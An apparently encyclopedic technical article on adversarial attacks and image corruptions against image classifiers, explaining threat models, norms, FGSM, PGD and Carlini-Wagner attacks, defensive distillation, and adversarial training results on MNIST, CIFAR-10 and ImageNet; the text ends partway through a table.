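# Early defences of image classifiers against adversarial attacks and image corruptions, and how their robustness was measured

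## What adversarial examples and image corruptions are

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that reads an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Networks that do this well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on altered ones, and researchers distinguish two kinds of alteration. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A corruption is a change that was not chosen to fool the classifier, such as motion blur, sensor noise, fog or heavy compression. In 2017 and 2018 many groups proposed defences against one or the other. Much of the argument that followed was about how to measure robustness, specifically which changes an attacker may make, how large they may be, and how much the attacker knows.

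### Worst case and average case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and defined them through an optimisation problem. Write x for an image of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) for the label that the classifier returns, and l for some wrong label. They looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

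minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The symbol ‖r‖₂ stands for the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel value in the legal range. Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, and searches inside that budget for the change that does most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write S for the set of allowed changes and score a network by

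the average over images x with correct labels y of [ the maximum over δ in S of J(x + δ, y) ]

where J is the loss, the quantity that training reduces and that grows as the network gives the right label less probability. If one counts errors instead of losses, the result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget.

Corruptions call for a different average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper behind the ImageNet-C benchmark, define corruption robustness as

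the average over corruptions c of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Nobody consults the classifier before picking c. They set this against adversarial robustness, which they write as the minimum over small δ of P[ f(x + δ) = y ]. Read literally, their formula makes the attacker choose a single δ for all images at once. Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average, so that the attacker fits a fresh change to every image, and this is what people normally mean. The German standard DIN SPEC 92001-2:2020 also contrasts corruption robustness with adversarial robustness, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes.

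The two measures can differ greatly. Szegedy and colleagues found changes to handwritten digits, averaging about 0.06 per pixel, that reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

### Budgets, norms and datasets

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Some attacks use L0, the number of pixels altered. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning one grey pixel from fully off to fully on is a change of 1.0 in both L2 and L∞. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, however, an L2 change of 1.0 moves each value by only 0.018, which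 is fewer than 5 of the 256 possible levels. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels is a change of 0.031 in L∞ and 1.74 in L2. A limit on the size of a change is therefore close to meaningless without its norm. The scale matters too, since some papers count in levels from 0 to 255 and others in fractions of 1.

None of these norms measures how different two images look to people. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range raises each value by about 25 levels, three times a budget of 8, but hardly anyone would think its content had changed. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they use the usual ones because earlier papers did.

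Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST holds handwritten digits in 10 classes, as grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, also in 10 classes, of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. The version of ImageNet used for these tests has 1,000 classes and photographs of many sizes, which are rescaled or cropped to each network's fixed input size. Inception v3, a Google network used in many attack papers, takes inputs of 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203 values. Results do not carry over easily from one dataset to another. An ε of 0.25 is common on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits easily, but it would badly degrade a photograph.

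### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder. How much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore aimed at the label that the network considered least likely.

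A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Papers define these terms differently. Kurakin and colleagues use "black box" for an attack they built without access to the model and demonstrated on a phone app. Mądry and colleagues use it for an attacker who may know the rough architecture and the training data.

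Attackers without access to a model can still fool it, because an adversarial image computed against one model often fools another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested it by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves. They computed adversarial examples on a network trained on one half and scaled the changes up to an average size of 0.1. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half got 98% of these images wrong, and a network trained on the other half got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. At the original size of about 0.06, the two networks' error rates were 26.2% and 5.9%, so an attacker who relies on transfer needs to make larger changes.

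Security researchers had separately arrived at a similar idea. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker with "limited knowledge" knows the type of classifier and how it represents a file, but not the trained model or its training data. The attacker collects similar data, labelled by the target classifier if possible, then trains a surrogate classifier on it and attacks the surrogate.

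### Why a tiny change is enough

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". One image scores +0.5, and an attacker may change each of its values by 8/255, about 0.031.

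If the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each of the 3,072 terms falls by 0.01 × 8/255. The score therefore drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, to −0.46, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the changes mostly cancel. The average change in the score is then zero, and its typical size (one standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. Random noise would have to shift the score by almost 29 times that typical size to change the label, which in practice never happens.

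The aligned shift is √n times the random one, where n is the number of pixel values. This factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 518 for the input of Inception v3. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the maximum change per pixel stays the same. This is also why robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

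Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train. Their best evidence was that an attack derived from the linear explanation worked on deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected the opposite cause, rare "pockets" of error that lie close to nearly every image but that random sampling almost never hits.

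### The attacks used as yardsticks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The gradient ∇J lists, for each pixel value, how steeply the loss rises as the value increases, and the network can compute it in a single backward pass. FGSM keeps only the signs and takes one step of the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The FGSM step would be the worst change within an L∞ budget if the loss were linear in the pixels. It is also the worst change for a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of such a model on MNIST threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. On Inception v3, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved accuracy at their smallest budget, 2 levels out of 255. Accuracy barely fell further with larger budgets up to 32 levels, which suggests that one long straight step overshoots.

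Iterative FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method, recomputes the gradient along the way. It begins at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

where α is a small step, one level in their experiments, and Clip returns every value to within ε of the original and to the legal range. To aim at a target label, the attacker steps so as to lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

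Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the general form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest point inside the allowed set. For an L∞ budget, this is the same clipping as before. As the term is commonly used, PGD also starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues, who also train networks on PGD examples, repeat the search from many random starts so that one unlucky start does not make a network look robust. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library, treats the basic iterative method as L∞ PGD without the random start. Before these names were in use, Biggio and colleagues' algorithm already took gradient steps of fixed length and projected the result back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance.

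FGSM, its iterative form and PGD all maximise the loss within a given budget. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a two-class linear classifier with score s(x) = w·x + b, where the shortest way to the other label runs straight to the boundary:

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes it moves towards the nearest boundary, so the attack is untargeted. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average DeepFool change was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, since FGSM works to an L∞ budget and does not try to keep L2 small.

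The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack aims at a chosen label t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z denotes the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The term g stays positive while another class outscores t and stops falling once t leads by κ, so a larger κ yields an example that the network misclassifies with more confidence. A binary search finds a small constant c that still produces the target label. Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimise over v, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping. The method is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, but it finds much smaller changes. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, its average L2 distance was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner also built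 L0 and L∞ versions.

An attack can only establish an upper bound on a network's robustness. If it fails, this may mean that no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size, or that the search was too weak to find one. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet trials with random targets, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images and its iterative version on 99%, against the same undefended network.

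### Defensive distillation and the position at the start of 2017

Defensive distillation fell to exactly this weakness of measurement. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing networks. It relies on the softmax, the final step that turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities, with an added temperature T:

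probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at high T and records its probabilities for every training image, for example 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one". They then train a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at high T, and run it at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels at a time fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to smoothing, since gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

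Carlini and Wagner explained the tiny gradients differently. A network trained at T = 100 compensates for the division by making its logits about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 they are no longer divided. In their replication, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities then sit so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer helps find them, which later papers call gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses differences between logits, so the rounding does not affect it, and it succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms. For random targets, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still a very small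 change. Examples with a high κ, computed on an ordinary network, also transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker does not need the distilled network's gradients.

The other early remedy was adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this error under FGSM, the same one-step attack used in training. Carlini and Wagner judged that many of the early defences had failed or helped only marginally. Before trusting a new defence, they wanted designers to test it against at least the pair's own attacks and to check that adversarial examples made for an undefended network no longer fooled the defended one.

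## Training on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues wanted adversarial training to have a goal that did not depend on any particular attack. They proposed training networks to minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget, using PGD to approximate the worst case.

### The objective and the training loop

Write θ for the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues look for the weights that

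minimise over θ the average over images x with labels y of [ the maximum over δ in S of J(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the changed images. If the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed change to a typical image causes a high loss, whichever method the attacker uses. Training on FGSM examples fits the same formula, but it approximates the inner maximum by treating the loss as linear.

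For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start each image at a random point within the budget.
2. Take a fixed number of PGD steps, projecting the image back into the budget after each one.
3. Compute the loss on the finished adversarial images, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8 levels out of 255, and the attack took 7 steps of 2 levels. A pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next two steps move it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. On MNIST the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. Every step needs a forward and backward pass, so one weight update takes about 8 times as much computation as usual on CIFAR-10 and about 41 times as much on MNIST.

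The network trains only on the altered images. Earlier adversarial training used both clean and altered images, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

### Whether gradient steps find the worst case

The argument works only if PGD gets near the true maximum of the loss within the budget. A deep network's loss has many local maxima there, and earlier researchers had assumed that the search was hopeless and used the linear approximation instead. Mądry and colleagues tested this assumption by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from each dataset, continuing until the loss levelled off.

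The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD, and that a network which resists PGD therefore resists all such attackers. They conceded that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient search does not reach. Ten images is also a small sample, regardless of the number of restarts per image.

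### What Danskin's theorem contributes

The weight update in step 3 treats the adversarial image as fixed. But the worst change δ depends on the weights, and when they move, a different δ may become the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when one may ignore this. Let

φ(θ) = the maximum over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

where g is the loss on one image. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with both gradients taken over the weights. One can find the worst change, hold it still and differentiate as usual.

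The theorem assumes that g has continuous gradients and that δ* is a true maximum, but neither assumption holds here. Common network parts such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues replied that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. When PGD finds a local maximum, one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against that adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its practical results.

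Mądry and colleagues also derived a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, who co-wrote that paper, gives a short counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. It has a single weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss g(θ, δ) = θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step of any size moves θ below zero and raises the worst-case loss.

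The reasoning in the original proof was that because the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, it must fall in the opposite direction. But when there are several maximisers, it can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero. This example refutes the corollary, although it doesn't show that training gets stuck at a bad weight, since θ = 0 is already the best one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains the practical concern that an update which makes a network less sensitive to one adversarial version of an image may make it more sensitive to another.

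Scattered maxima of equal height therefore make the outer problem harder, although they help with the inner one. Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several adversarial examples into one safer direction. On CIFAR-10 this raised robustness faster early in training. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's internal values), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the weight update is therefore mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' training runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

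### Capacity and results

Robust classification needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the small squares of perturbations that an L∞ budget allows around each point. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more. The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tried had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. Small networks like this classified digits well when trained on clean images, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

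On CIFAR-10 the group compared a standard residual network with one ten times wider. All figures are accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, clean images | 92.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
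| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on PGD examples raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. The same network trained on FGSM examples scored 0.0%. The extra width added 7.9 points to clean accuracy but only 2.1 points to accuracy under attack. The paper described the CIFAR-10 robustness as far from satisfactory.

PGD training worked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. These figures differ only because the attacks varied in strength. Attacks transferred from an independently trained copy did less damage, leaving accuracy at 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

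The MNIST figure has held up well under L∞ attacks, the kind the network was meant to resist. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, cite a later attack that lowered it only to 88.79%, and their own collection of L∞ attacks left it at 88%. They still criticised the network on several points, including the reason for its robustness.

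### Rounding the pixels on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of an average MNIST image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. If every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 before classification, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can change at most 6% of the rounded pixels, because only those that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the halfway mark. When they rounded the inputs of a network without adversarial training, white-box iterative FGSM caused at most 11.4% error, compared with 10.7% for the PGD-trained network in its hardest test.

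The PGD-trained network seems to have learned much the same trick. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter ignores pixels below some threshold and passes on the rest. The researchers stressed that the network had learned this by itself. When they tried building such features into a network by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

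The 11.4% figure probably makes rounding look more robust than it is, because rounding masks gradients. Schott and colleagues trained their own network on rounded digits and attacked it in several ways, some of which didn't need its gradients. At ε = 0.3 it kept 64% accuracy, against 88% for the PGD-trained network. They nevertheless describe PGD training as not much better than rounding, which is true when measured by the median change needed to cause an error, 0.34 for both networks. The PGD-trained network's accuracy stays high up to the perturbation size used in training, then falls sharply just above it.

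A budget this large causes another problem on MNIST. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a model that rounds its inputs and so resists changes of up to about 0.5. Some changes within that limit make people read the image as a different digit. The old and new images are identical after rounding, so the model confidently gives both the old label, which the usual score counts as a success.

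None of this explains the CIFAR-10 result, since photographs are full of intermediate pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple clean-up step for ImageNet. The objection does show that 89% on MNIST is little evidence of how a defence will perform on harder images.

### Protection under other norms

Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network against L2 attacks using PGD, and reported good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues attacked the same network with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the network's predicted label. This attack needed a median change of 1.4, whereas their gradient-following L2 attack had needed 4.8. The combined L2 attacks fooled an undefended network at a median of 1.1.

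PGD training made the network less robust to L0 attacks, which needed to alter a median of 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended network. The threshold filters probably explain both findings. Small changes to a dark pixel don't affect the filter's output, so the gradient doesn't help an attacker, but an L2 or L0 attacker can change a few pixels enough to cross the threshold. PGD training still gave some protection against L2 attacks. With L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, the PGD-trained network kept 35% accuracy and the undefended one 8%.

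Defended networks also misclassify images changed in ways that no norm captures well. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20°, which alone caused under 5% error, and then ran iterative FGSM. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the PGD-trained one. When they also flipped five random pixels, both fell below 50%.

In defence of the method, its objective only covered robustness to the changes in S. One version of the paper's abstract describes a guarantee against "any adversary", but the version Mądry and colleagues published at ICLR 2018 refers to "a well-defined class of adversaries". Only the second wording is defensible. A user who wants robustness to rotations has to include them in S, and nobody has a complete list of the changes that belong there.

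### The cost in clean accuracy

PGD training raised the wide CIFAR-10 network's error on clean images from 4.8% to 12.7%. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) lists several studies that found a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and others in which adversarial training made accuracy and robustness very uneven across classes.

Ordinary networks show something similar. Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) and fitted a curve to the L∞ change needed to fool them:

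L∞ distance = [4.3 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5] × 10⁻²

By this fit, a perturbation of about 0.033 is enough to fool a network with 70% accuracy, and about 0.016 is enough for one with 80%. The fit only shows a correlation among existing designs, so it doesn't settle whether the conflict between accuracy and robustness is avoidable.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, for some small η.

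With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone is almost useless, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

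No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. After the attack, 95% of inputs from class +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. They look exactly like the 5% of unattacked inputs from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy in each class can label at most a fifth of those unattacked inputs as +1, so it can label at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs correctly. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

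This may not carry over well to photographs, because the toy problem assumes that an attacker can reverse the most accurate cues within the budget. People recognise cats and dogs accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs contain better cues, even if networks do not learn them.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier on robust and non-robust features, with the attacker and defender taking turns to give the best response to the other's last move. It proves that this process may never converge, even though a robust equilibrium exists. The toy problem above suggests why. If the defender retrains fully on attacked data, it learns to associate the weak features with the wrong class, and the attacker can then exploit this by leaving those features unchanged.

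### Why robustness needs more examples

Another explanation for the poor CIFAR-10 figures is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes whose examples scatter around opposite mean vectors, μ and −μ. Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of μ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each feature has standard deviation 5. The natural way to learn the weights w is to multiply each training example by its label and average the results.

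With a single training example, the weight vector w is mostly noise, but the classifier is still over 99.9% accurate. Its score for a new example averages about 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.5 can lower that score by half the sum of the absolute weights. Noise raises the sum to about 40,700, so the score falls by about 20,300 and the classifier gets almost every example wrong.

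With 25 training examples, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of five and the sum drops to about 11,700. The same attack now removes only about 5,800 from the score, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%. The random errors in w hardly matter for clean inputs, where they mostly cancel, but an attacker can exploit them all at once. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the number of examples any learning method needs for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while one example is enough for clean accuracy.

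Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that adversarial training may lower robust accuracy when there are few training examples. Their result concerns a class of visible changes, so it does not directly apply to the tiny L∞ perturbations used here.

### How the recipe developed

Later researchers kept the loop and changed the loss, the data and the network. Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced a loss called TRADES, which separates the two goals:

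average over x, y of [ J(θ; x, y) + β · the maximum over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) denotes the network's class probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term penalises errors on the clean image, and the second penalises changes in the prediction when the image is perturbed within the budget, whether or not the prediction is right. Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

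Data made a larger difference. PGD-trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse during training while the training loss still falls. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. Diffusion models make these images by removing noise step by step. In the recipe the paper follows, the diffusion model needs no real images beyond the classifier's training set. The paper's CIFAR-10 comparison uses AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. In the table, WRN stands for a wide residual network, followed by its depth and width factor, and ViT stands for a vision transformer. All the networks were trained against the L∞ budget of 8/255.

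| Network | Generated images | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |

L∞ robustness rose by 8 points with the first million images, even though the network was slightly shallower, so the gain did not come from a larger network. The runs with more images also lasted longer, but doubling the training time alone at 1 million images added only 0.6 points. Between the third and fourth rows, L∞ robustness rose by 3.4 points while L2 robustness fell by 0.5, so scale does not necessarily help against a norm that the network did not train on.

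Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model as a teacher. While the classifier trains on an adversarial image, an added loss term pulls its internal features towards those that the frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. With this term, the transformer reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached without adversarial training. Adversarial training may still reduce clean accuracy, because the same transformer trained on 50 million clean images might score higher. On ImageNet, with half the budget, Huang and colleagues' two best networks reached 76% to 77% clean and about 56% robust accuracy.

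Researchers are also still revising the attack used in training. Cevher argues that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the wrong objective for PGD because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose one change to an image leaves the correct class at 0.40 and two others at 0.30 each, while a second leaves the correct class at 0.45 and a single rival at 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher after the first change, although only the second causes an error. Cevher and his co-authors have the attack maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, trying each wrong class in turn, and they report no robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

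It is hard to say how much further robustness can improve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which CIFAR-10 robustness grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. That figure is best read as a projected ceiling, since it is far above the 72% that Huang and colleagues measured. Part of the remaining 10% comes from altered images that also fool people. The labels on these images are wrong, so a better network would not help.

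## Single-step and ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet

PGD training requires extra computation, which was manageable on small images, but ImageNet networks already needed many machines for ordinary training. The first attempts to make them robust therefore used attacks that compute a single gradient.

### Early results with one gradient step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each handling batches of 32 images. They replaced 16 images in every batch with adversarial versions. With a single-step attack, this takes 48 forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 32 in ordinary training. Their iterative attack, which takes 20 steps when each pixel may change by up to 16 levels, would need 352. When they trained on iterative examples, they gained no robustness and lost clean accuracy.

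The attack they settled on takes one step towards the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y_LL))

Kurakin and colleagues preferred this method to FGSM because a network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images with a budget of 16 levels more accurately (87.0%) than clean images (76.6%). FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, and they suspected that the network had learned to read the label from the pattern of the change. They called this label leaking, and it disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely label.

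Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, later saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 in a network that had never trained on FGSM images. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images. In similar networks, they found that the gradient a short way along the FGSM direction tended to point slightly against the gradient at the clean image. Moving further in the original direction could then lower the loss and help the network classify the image correctly.

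At a budget of 16 levels, Kurakin and colleagues' network classified 73.9% of single-step adversarial images correctly, against 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3, and its accuracy on clean images was less than a point lower. It classified only 1.5% correctly under the iterative version of the same attack. However, iterative examples transferred poorly between models. Those that fooled one copy of Inception v3 fooled a second copy 13% of the time, compared with 56% for FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this gave the network some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

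### How a network can weaken its own attack

Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step training can reach a low training loss without producing a robust network. It replaces the worst-case loss in the min-max objective with the loss at the end of a single gradient step. That loss is small if the network is robust, because no change within the budget raises its loss much. It is also small if the loss surface bends so sharply near each image that the gradient points towards a harmless change, while harmful changes remain elsewhere in the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum.

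Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8 levels in either direction. The loss is 0.1 at the original value and rises gently to 0.2 at +8. In the other direction, it dips slightly and then climbs to 3 at −8. FGSM follows the slope at the original value and moves to +8. An attacker who first moves to −4, past the dip, can follow the slope there to −8. Training on FGSM examples does not remove the high loss at −8, because FGSM never reaches it.

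Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in Kurakin and colleagues' network, using 1,000 test images. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

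The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so it had not vanished as it does with defensive distillation. But it was a poor guide to where the loss was high. The network had learned this gradient masking during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a separate term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows from how a defence is built.

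### Weaker attackers that did better

Comparing attacks on that same network gives the clearest evidence. The table gives top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. All the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels and aimed at the least likely label.

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
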